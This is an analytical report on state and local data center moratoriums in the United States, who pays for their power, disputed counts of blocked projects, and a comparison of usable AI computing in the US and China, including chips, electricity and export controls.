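Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14, 2026, that stops state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. It was the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) calls it a ban, but the order is narrower. National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* lists the exceptions:

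- Applications that the state had accepted as complete before July 14 can proceed.
- Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research are exempt.
- The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can continue.

The pause lasts until state officials finish a general study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed end date. Grid operators in New York had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in May 2026, more than 8 of which arrived during 2025.

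In June the state legislature passed a stricter bill that would impose a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more and eventually require data centers to get 90% of their power from renewable sources, according to Mondaq's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, as WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the legislature's bill.

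Hochul has suggested that developers pay host communities $1 million per megawatt. For the 300-megawatt campus, that would be $300 million, or about 2.6% of its total cost. A developer could absorb that more easily than a year's delay, during which it would earn nothing on the land and equipment it had already bought.

### Texas's two pauses

Texas imposed two freezes, and only one has ended. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to join the state's grid. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped its first group study of large users and stopped giving data centers of 75 megawatts or more approval to start drawing power. On September 21, Abbott told the state environmental agency to halt data center permits until ERCOT finished the audit.

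The agency resumed permits on November 16. As far as public records showed, the grid pause was still in place on November 28, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT is due to report by December 10, and state utility commissioners plan to discuss the findings on December 17. A 300-megawatt campus could therefore get its air permit in late November and still have no date for receiving power.

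The audit covers each project's owners, financing, tax breaks, power, water and plans to limit noise and traffic. Officials had little of this information before. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of the 377 data center companies that the state had surveyed on water and power replied. After Abbott made answering a condition of connecting to the grid, ERCOT received answers from 93% of 465 projects.

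The Texas queue held more than 1,800 requests for 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record demand. In September ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, provisionally put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier, equal to nearly three-quarters of that record, and it excluded projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from the first study.

Projects with their own power are exempt from the grid pause, which makes on-site gas more attractive. Despite a permit freeze that should have temporarily closed that route, the environmental agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centers within days of Abbott's September letter, according to a report by the advocacy groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that Kern describes. Abbott's press secretary said that no permits had been approved. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*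 reports that the groups also found construction permits going through, and that the agency responded by suspending them and shutting down its automated filing system.

The rules could tighten again within weeks. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election and takes office on January 19, 2027, has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws.

### Local moratoriums

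By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county with a data center moratorium (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Jefferson Public Radio counts more than 300 places with bans or moratoriums. Most are pauses while officials write standards. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

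East Fishkill, a town north of New York City, adopted a three-year pause on data center development after a possible 1-gigawatt project appeared in the state's grid queue. The statewide pause might end in 2027, but the town's would keep that site closed until 2029.

Developers complain more about the number of rules and how quickly they change than about any single rule. According to Aton, differing local standards add time and expense, and companies would have to lobby hundreds of governments one by one. A new board may replace the rules after a company has already bought land and paid for studies. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House energy committee, argues more broadly that the industry needs to develop in the United States and not in China.

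A moratorium in one county doesn't necessarily reduce national data center capacity, because the developer can try another county. Relocating gets harder as more counties adopt moratoriums, and a new site may require a new grid study, which is among the slowest steps.

### Why residents object

In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed a data center in their community. Their main concern was the use of natural resources, ahead of worries about AI itself.

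Some objections are specific to a place. Josh Morgenthau, who owns a farm near East Fishkill, told WAMC (*Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax*, 2026) that the farm's aquifer had run dry in past years and that the farm had trucked in water. In Coweta County, Georgia, opposition grew after the utility moved to take about 300 properties for a transmission line to a data center that may be miles from them. Texans have objected to noise, light and exhaust from gas generators near their homes, and to large water users in a state prone to drought.

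Reason dismisses many fears about water and energy as disproven, but national averages can't show whether a particular farm will be affected. A campus that recirculates its cooling water may use very little, while one that evaporates water could strain a small aquifer. Neighbors can't tell which kind is planned unless the developer discloses it, and the Texas survey suggests that many developers don't.

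Residents also question what they get in return. Oracle representatives have said that the large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city, even after a tax reduction. The Texas Tribune put the number of workers needed to run it at about 100. Abilene's sales tax revenue was up 34% through May, but rents had risen by nearly half. Texas gives data center developers more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks.

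Some in the industry see organized campaigning behind the protests, and energy commentators have accused national environmental groups of funding local opposition. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that data centers meet the same resistance as solar farms and apartment buildings. Both claims may be partly true, but neither addresses residents' concerns about depleted aquifers and the loss of family land.

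### Who pays for the new power

A data center can raise electricity bills in other states. PJM pays power plants to be available, at prices set by auction, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and the annual total from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. New Jersey's utility board called the auction prices the main reason monthly household bills rose by about $23 to $28 in June 2025. FERC has said the market failed to keep up with the influx of large loads, though data centers are not the only cause of the increases and not every bill rose.

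A data center that pays its own bill in full can still raise other customers' bills, because PJM's capacity auction sets one price for roughly 149,000 megawatts. At $325 per megawatt-day, a 300-megawatt campus would owe about $36 million a year for capacity. Each extra dollar per megawatt-day costs all customers together about $54 million a year. The latest auction reached PJM's price cap and fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, so more demand would add to the shortage instead of the price.

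If a utility builds a substation for a data center campus and the developer then cancels, the utility may have to recover the cost from its customers, including households.

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417–3 on September 16, 2026. The bill proposes a standard under which new data centers of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full extra cost of the generation and lines that serve them, and give financial guarantees before construction. But state regulators would only have to consider the standard, generally within two years, and could reject it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico called it "basically a voluntary structure", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (2026). The data center industry objected to late changes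 in the text, as Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*.

Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill largely to reinforce the special rates that states were already setting for large users, according to Howland (2026) in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. Heinrich helped negotiate the permitting act, whose cost provision is closer to the firm requirement he wanted.

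Making a data center campus pay for its own substation would not undo the campus's effect on PJM's auction. In November, consumer advocates led by Ohio's state counsel asked FERC to block PJM's December auction (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*). The Energy Department has also told FERC that large users must fund the generation their projects require.

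## Counts of blocked American projects, set beside the Chinese cancellations

A group that tracks local opposition to American data centers counted about 120 projects that it blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026, with an announced value of almost $200 billion. Using a different measure, a firm that tracks construction estimates that more than 300 local bans are likely to delay only three projects.

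### What Data Center Watch counts

The larger count comes from Data Center Watch, which has tracked opposition since 2023. Gizmodo describes it as a project of 10a Labs, a firm that researches AI and tests AI systems for weaknesses. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for January to March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a second-quarter total of 45 projects worth $68 billion.

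A few very large campuses can dominate any quarter's total, so the lower figure for the second quarter of 2026 doesn't show that opposition was fading. Data Center Watch put the total for the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, well over half of the $156 billion that TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives for that whole year. The number of opposition groups held steady, at 833 in the first quarter of 2026 and 843 in the second.

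*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that about $64 billion of planned investment came to a halt in the third quarter. Cancellations are a narrower category than blocked or delayed projects, so this figure may not continue the series that counts those projects.

Data Center Watch's public summaries don't define "blocked" or "delayed", and they give one total for both. A campus that a county board rejected could therefore add as much to the total as one whose hearing slipped by two months. A block may also not be final, since several local governments have withdrawn or replaced their moratoriums after developers sued, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

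Data Center Watch sells the project-level data that could separate the two categories. It offers a short slide deck for general readers and a detailed report with the full list, and it priced one 2025 quarterly report at $2,500. Its likely customers are developers and investors who worry about opposition, so it has some reason to make the threat look large.

The second-quarter projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months. That share can't be applied to all new data centers, because a group that looks for opposition tends to find contested projects first. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 megawatts worldwide in the same six months. Data Center Watch's American total is larger, so it must include many smaller or older proposals.

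### Why the dollar values overstate lost capacity

The two quarters add up to $198 billion, or $1.65 billion per project. How much capacity that represents depends on what the announced values include. At Epoch AI's estimates of $38 billion per gigawatt for a fully equipped site and $12 billion without servers and networking, the total is

with servers and networking: 198 ÷ 38 ≈ 5.2 gigawatts

without them: 198 ÷ 12 = 16.5 gigawatts.

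The capacity that opposition removes should be well below whichever figure applies, because delayed projects can still open and many of the others would have failed anyway. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects developers to add 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030. If the disputed projects had the same 40% chance of being built on time, canceling all of them would reduce expected capacity by 2.1 to 6.6 gigawatts.

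Announced values tend to cover every phase of a campus. The developer Cloudburst, for example, announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in San Marcos, Texas, but planned only 50 megawatts for 2026. A company that loses a site before ordering servers can spend the server budget elsewhere. Some projects may also be counted more than once, if opponents delay them in one quarter and block them in the next.

### Where the 2.3-gigawatt figure comes from

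Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, published on October 18, 2026, brought the smaller count to a wide audience. The article drew on an X post from the day before by SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the building-level count of China's data centers. The analysis is by Maya Barkin, who specializes in site development and power, according to SemiAnalysis' *Maya Barkin*.

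Barkin found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with local moratoriums and judged that three of the projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

Barkin checked the projects one at a time and found that most moratoriums didn't cover the project's site, didn't apply to the permit it needed, or didn't overlap with its timeline. Suppose a county stops granting zoning approvals for a year while four developers are planning campuses nearby. One site is in a town outside the county's authority, another already has zoning approval, and a third won't need approval for two years. The pause delays only the fourth project, though a simple map would show the whole area as closed to data centers.

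The September estimate was lower, with 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts facing delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). The share therefore rose from about 7.5% to 11% by mid-October, which is still small.

The Tom's Hardware headline presents a forecast as a result, since Barkin estimated how much was likely to slip. The estimate also leaves out the pause on state environmental permits in Texas, the largest market. It covers only moratoriums, so it excludes losses that occur when a board rejects a single rezoning or a state office refuses land for a pipeline. Data Center Watch's total could include those losses without contradicting Barkin's estimate.

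SemiAnalysis sells the project list behind this figure too, and it has argued in public for months that fears about the buildout are exaggerated.

### The claim that half of 2026 capacity would slip

A separate dispute concerns data centers due to open in 2026. In February the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 of them, with 16 gigawatts of capacity, and predicted that 30% to 50% would be late (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). It found about 5 gigawatts under construction and no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that had not started by February had little chance of opening by December.

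Sightline forecast mostly delays rather than cancellations. Its database had only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Axios describes the projects due in 2026 as worldwide, while other outlets treat them as American.

On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. Other outlets then repeated the claim in stronger forms, much as happened with the figure of 80% idle capacity in China. TechRadar's headline, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, put cancellations first. Sims (2026) wrote in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that 16 gigawatts were stuck at the announced stage, apparently confusing the total with the 11 gigawatts that had not started. In late July, Patrizio (2026) repeated the claim in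 *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

In June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis responded in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They argue that Sightline mostly tracked large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed, and missed much of what was already being built. They also argue that many of the late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over the previous six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented sites. SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 21 gigawatts during the year.

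Even Sightline's forecast implied growth. If half of the 16 gigawatts were delayed, 8 gigawatts would still open, compared with the nearly 6 gigawatts the firm counted in 2025.

Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that some delays are real and give examples with different causes. The developer of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. Only about 25 megawatts were running in mid-December, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building. The first 50 megawatts were still completed quickly, by January or February, 10 or 11 months after the announcement.

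Project Jupiter, a large data center campus for Oracle in New Mexico, ran into permitting problems and opposition. Its developer planned two gas plants and asked for each to be treated as a minor source of pollution, with emissions just below the limit of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells in April 2026, but these still needed gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. According to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom*, Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to limit its liability for events outside its control.

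### What developers had built by late 2026

Satellite images provide a check on the counts for both countries. By November 2026, the United States had 65 gigawatts of data centers in operation and 58 gigawatts under construction, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Cleanview, which also sells its data, counts construction as starting when the foundation and steel go in.

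Cleanview doesn't report how much capacity opened during the year, but its figures for construction starts allow an estimate. Developers started building 38 gigawatts in the latest 12 months, twice as much as in the previous 12, which implies about 19 gigawatts between late 2024 and late 2025. If a building takes 15 months on average, most of those 19 gigawatts would open in 2026.

That is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 gigawatts and far above the 5 gigawatts that Sightline found under construction, so Sightline seems to have missed much of the buildout. The estimate is rough because the largest buildings may take longer than 15 months, and openings can't be fully counted until the year is over.

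Sightline's delay rate has better support. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction is delaying nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, which is close to the low end of Sightline's range. American developers are building so much that they can miss a large share of their opening dates and still set records.

### Why record opposition and record construction coexist

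Opponents mostly stop projects that are still proposals, and most of the capacity due in the next year or so is past that stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project fairly safe once its developer has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits. They find that opposition often stops speculative rezonings but rarely slows a funded project that is under way. Barkin and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 in their top 20 states is already under construction.

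Many developers also withdraw a proposal before a vote, to avoid a public defeat that opponents elsewhere could cite, and then file again in a friendlier county. The largest companies buy land in several places so that they can move a project this way. One planned data center could therefore count as blocked in two counties and then open in a third.

Many bans also cover places where nobody planned to build. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 though no specific project had been proposed, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers had approached neighboring towns. Maine nearly adopted a statewide ban, which its governor vetoed in April, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts planned there.

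New York, by contrast, had only 205 megawatts in operation in July but 9,797 megawatts planned, according to *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026). Its pause on state permits could send much of that capacity to other states. Moving could become harder, because the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause in nine states, according to Cleanview. Together, those states hold 41% of planned capacity.

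Any effect of blocked projects on US capacity should appear mainly from 2028. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so many of the proposals that opponents stopped in 2026 were not due to open before 2028. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and developers haven't started most of it. Texas accounts for almost 30%.

Rystad Energy expects the pauses to delay about 1 gigawatt nationwide if Texas does not stop issuing permits again, and about 3 gigawatts if Texas stops issuing them until September 2027. Another year of pauses would raise the delay to more than 10 gigawatts. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

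Any effect of opposition would probably appear first in construction starts. These fell from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.4 in the third, and the number of buildings fell from 96 to 65. In October alone, developers started 4.6 gigawatts, although three very large buildings made up more than a third of that. Opposition could have caused some of the third-quarter fall, but one weak quarter followed by a strong month is not much evidence.

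### American and Chinese losses side by side

The closest Chinese equivalent to Data Center Watch's count is Reuters' review of government procurement notices.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the count covers | Canceled data center projects in public procurement records | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed |
| Who counts | Reuters, a news agency | Data Center Watch, which sells the full list |
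| Total | More than 100 in 18 months, to July 2025 | About 120 in six months, to June 2026 |
| Stage of loss | Often around the tender; some may have been further along | Mostly zoning and permits, before construction |
| Cause | Not in the count; other reporting points to a lack of customers or usable chips | Local opposition, by definition; other trackers also find shortages of power and equipment |
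| Money sunk | Unknown; about a third of the full cost if the building was finished | Usually land, design and legal fees |
| Does the project move? | Probably seldom, though the sponsor may hold a new tender | Often, to another county or state |

The American list grew by about 20 projects a month and the Chinese one by fewer than six, but this doesn't show that the United States loses more projects. Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, while Reuters counted only cancellations. Reuters' count would leave out a Chinese project that is two years late or a finished center with no tenants.

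An American cloud company can often move a blocked project to another state, because it mainly wants the computing. A Chinese city that sponsors a computing center wants one of its own, so a center in another province is no use to it.

The Chinese and American projects differ most clearly in demand. Many Chinese local projects failed, or opened and stood idle, because they lacked customers or had chips that customers did not want. In the United States, tenants take new space almost as soon as it is ready. The research firm DatacenterHawk put the worldwide vacancy rate at 1.8% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 3.5% a year earlier, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Customers leased about 18 gigawatts worldwide that quarter, including 13.5 in North America. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) puts the value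 of binding leases signed in 2026 by mid-October at just under $1 trillion.

Some blocked American projects may have had no tenant, despite strong overall demand, and even a signed lease is only a promise to pay. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a Texas campus of up to 400 megawatts, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for customers. A year later, Knuhtsen and colleagues had seen no news of it. Chinese cities also planned data centers before finding users, but the American sponsors of such projects usually give up before building anything. The Week cites a Bloomberg columnist's estimate that first-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline, so there may be many more projects like APR's.

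Some demand in China also goes unmet for lack of power or chips, as the waits for substations and Tencent's GPU shortage show. The project that stopped because of Beijing's rule against foreign chips is more like an American project refused a permit than one canceled for lack of demand.

Some American companies spend heavily before they lose a site. Amazon paid $427 million in 2026 for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, about four times its assessed value, because the zoning seemed to allow data centers. It filed plans for four buildings in July, but in October it agreed never to build data centers there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Amazon will give the county 25 acres and $5 million, and most of the land will go to housing and other uses. It keeps valuable property but may not recover the premium it paid for a data center site.

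## Estimates of chips, power and spending: what limits each country's usable computing

China has far more electricity than the United States, but American companies spend far more on data centers than Chinese companies do. How much AI a country can run also depends on its supply of chips, and plenty of one input can't make up for a lack of another.

### Electricity

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). The Chinese government plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. In 2024 China added 429 gigawatts and the United States added 51, according to a letter from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer to the White House science office (Lehane, 2025).

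These capacity figures are for power plants running at full output, but wind and solar plants produce much less on average. If the planned 1,000 gigawatts of renewables averaged a fifth of their maximum, they would supply 200 gigawatts. That is still about eight times the capacity of all China's data centers, which SemiAnalysis estimates at 24 gigawatts.

Data centers use only 1.68% of China's electricity, according to The Strategist. Caixin Global's *How to Balance Deployment of Power-Hungry Data Centers?* (2025) gives a forecast of 400 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030 and calls that 6% of national consumption. The percentage looks too high, since 400 billion kilowatt-hours is less than 4% of what China generated in 2025, but the national supply is ample at either percentage.

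The US data center fleet is larger than China's and draws on a smaller electricity supply. If its 56 gigawatts run at an average of 70% of capacity, they use about 340 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly 8% of national generation.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), consistent with Bloomberg's June figure of $725 billion. The total covers projects worldwide and includes some spending on Amazon warehouses. Outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity, so Microsoft could not spend as quickly as it had planned and cut its forecast by $5 billion in October.

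Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. All three spent more cash than their businesses brought in, for the first time on record. ByteDance spends more than any of them but is private. If it spends half as much as the other three combined, and the state spends the $59 billion a year in its reported draft plan, the Chinese total is

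80 + 40 + 59 = $179 billion a year,

about a quarter of what the four American companies spend.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates what a 400-megawatt AI data center would cost to build and run for three years. It compares Nvidia's GB200 systems with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, and with Nvidia's older H200. The totals and last row of the table below follow from ChinaTalk's figures.

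| | US site, GB200 | Chinese site, Huawei | Chinese site, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Training speed, petaflops | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
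| Petaflops per million dollars | 24 | 18 | 14 |

The speeds are below the manufacturers' ratings because chips often wait for data from memory. ChinaTalk assumes 200 operations for each byte a chip reads, so a GB200 rack that reads 576 terabytes a second reaches about 115 petaflops.

At ChinaTalk's prices, a Chinese site using H200s would come close to an American one in speed but cost much more. Those prices don't support ChinaTalk's conclusion that the Chinese site would get about as much computing per dollar. Its hardware costs are also probably too low, because they mostly leave out the network between racks. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 400-megawatt site would cost about $15 billion before running costs.

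### Chips

Epoch AI estimates how much computing Huawei and Nvidia will each produce in 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing, which would put the national total near 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. These percentages compare producers rather than countries, because Chinese companies still buy some Nvidia chips and American companies also use chips that Google and Amazon design.

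The main limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

- 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory. They suit the stage of inference in which a model reads a request, but are weaker at writing the answer.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before US controls or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
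- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The smuggling figures are speculative, but even if smugglers supplied ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into each square millimeter as the one Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three for similar work at Taiwan's TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Wafer capacity is less of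 a limit for now. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company is not expanding AI chip sales abroad because it cannot meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

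Huawei's systems also do less computing per watt. A CloudMatrix 384 is nearly twice as fast as a GB200 rack but draws about 600 kilowatts, compared with the rack's 145, so its performance per watt is roughly half. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200's generation, so the gap is likely to grow.

### A model of usable computing

A simple formula combines these inputs:

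usable computing = powered capacity × share holding accelerators × performance per watt × effective utilization

| Assumption, end of 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Powered capacity | 24 GW | 56 GW |
| Share holding accelerators | 25% | 40% |
| Performance per watt | 440 EFLOPS per GW | 620 EFLOPS per GW |
| Effective utilization | 45% | 60% |
| Usable computing | 1,188 EFLOPS | 8,333 EFLOPS |

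Under these assumptions, the United States has about seven times as much usable computing as China. The capacity figures come from SemiAnalysis's count of buildings, and the other figures need explanation.

- **Share holding accelerators.** MIIT's total for June 2026 equals about 2.2 million H100s if it counts in 16-bit numbers. They would need about 4 gigawatts with cooling, and Huawei chips would need more, so 6 gigawatts, or 25%, is reasonable. The American 40% is 22 gigawatts. Nvidia's entire output for 2025 and 2026 would fill about 27 gigawatts of sites like ChinaTalk's worldwide, and Google's and Amazon's chips would fill more.
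- **Performance per watt.** The American figure assumes GB200 systems throughout. The Chinese one assumes that half the power goes to H200s and half to Huawei systems. Both are generous, because each fleet includes older chips. ChinaTalk also gives both countries a PUE of 1.11. At the 1.34 average for China's largest facilities, the Chinese figure would be about a fifth lower.
- **Effective utilization.** ChinaTalk uses 60%, midway between 80% for training and 40% for inference. The Chinese figure is midway between that and Inspur's national average of 30%. Both probably count some wasted work as use.

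The accelerator shares are the weakest assumptions. The American lead would fall to five times if 35% of Chinese capacity held accelerators, and would rise to almost nine times if 50% of American capacity did.

### Changing one factor at a time

Each row of the next table changes only one factor. The American rows use the 2.3 gigawatts that Maya Barkin of SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay and the 10 gigawatts that Rystad Energy thinks another year of state pauses could delay.

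| Change | Factor | New national total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese owners find work for idle chips | Utilization, 45% to 60% | 1,584 EFLOPS | 33% |
| China gets more chips of the same kinds | Accelerator share, 25% to 40% | 1,901 EFLOPS | 60% |
| China gets chips as efficient as the GB200 | Performance per watt, 440 to 620 | 1,674 EFLOPS | 41% |
| China finishes its scheduled projects | Capacity, 24 to 44 GW | 2,178 EFLOPS | 83% |
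| US moratoriums delay nothing | Capacity, 56 to 58.3 GW | 8,675 EFLOPS | 4% |
| US approvals free 10 GW | Capacity, 56 to 66 GW | 9,821 EFLOPS | 18% |

Finishing the scheduled Chinese projects looks most valuable only because the formula assumes that accelerators always use a quarter of total capacity. The 20 new gigawatts would need 5 gigawatts of chips, or about 2.5 million at the CloudMatrix's power draw, which is well over a year and a half of Huawei's production. If China built the data centers but got no more chips, accelerators would use a smaller share of capacity and usable computing would not change.

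Raising the accelerator share to 40% would take about 1.8 million Huawei chips. Because these chips are less efficient than the H200s in the mix, the gain would be about 44% instead of 60%. Finding work for idle chips is the cheapest of the Chinese gains because it needs no new hardware, but it does need customers and software that runs on the installed chips.

The table understates the effect of faster American approvals because most large new sites are for AI. If all 2.3 gigawatts of delayed capacity powered accelerators, American computing would grow by about 10%, or 856 EFLOPS, almost three-quarters of China's total in the model. Ten gigawatts of AI sites would add 45%, but they would need about 3.9 million GB200-class chips, two-thirds of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, so American developers could also run short of chips.

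### Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad

The model leaves out data centers that Chinese companies use in other countries. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas capacity leased by large Chinese cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. If all 2 gigawatts were used for accelerators, they would make up 25% of the AI capacity available to Chinese companies. Earlier estimates of this share ranged from 20% to 30%. The 2 gigawatts exclude hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

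Chinese companies' rental of computing abroad grew out of a gap in US export controls. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover a data center in Malaysia that rented computing to those companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered such rentals.

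A new BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers them explicitly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes its main terms:

- A license is necessary when a data center anywhere in the world gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".
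- Linked data centers count together, and access through an intermediary counts too.
- The rule can apply to chips that a foreign data center already has, if the operator starts using them for such a customer.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8 = 15,800, so the limit is

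12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

They would draw about 1 megawatt, so the limit is far too low for training a leading model. The rule also requires a license for remote access used to train models for the listed customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That could spare some of ByteDance's overseas computing.

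Operators that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and BIS will judge each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's full effect depends on how many licenses the agency grants.

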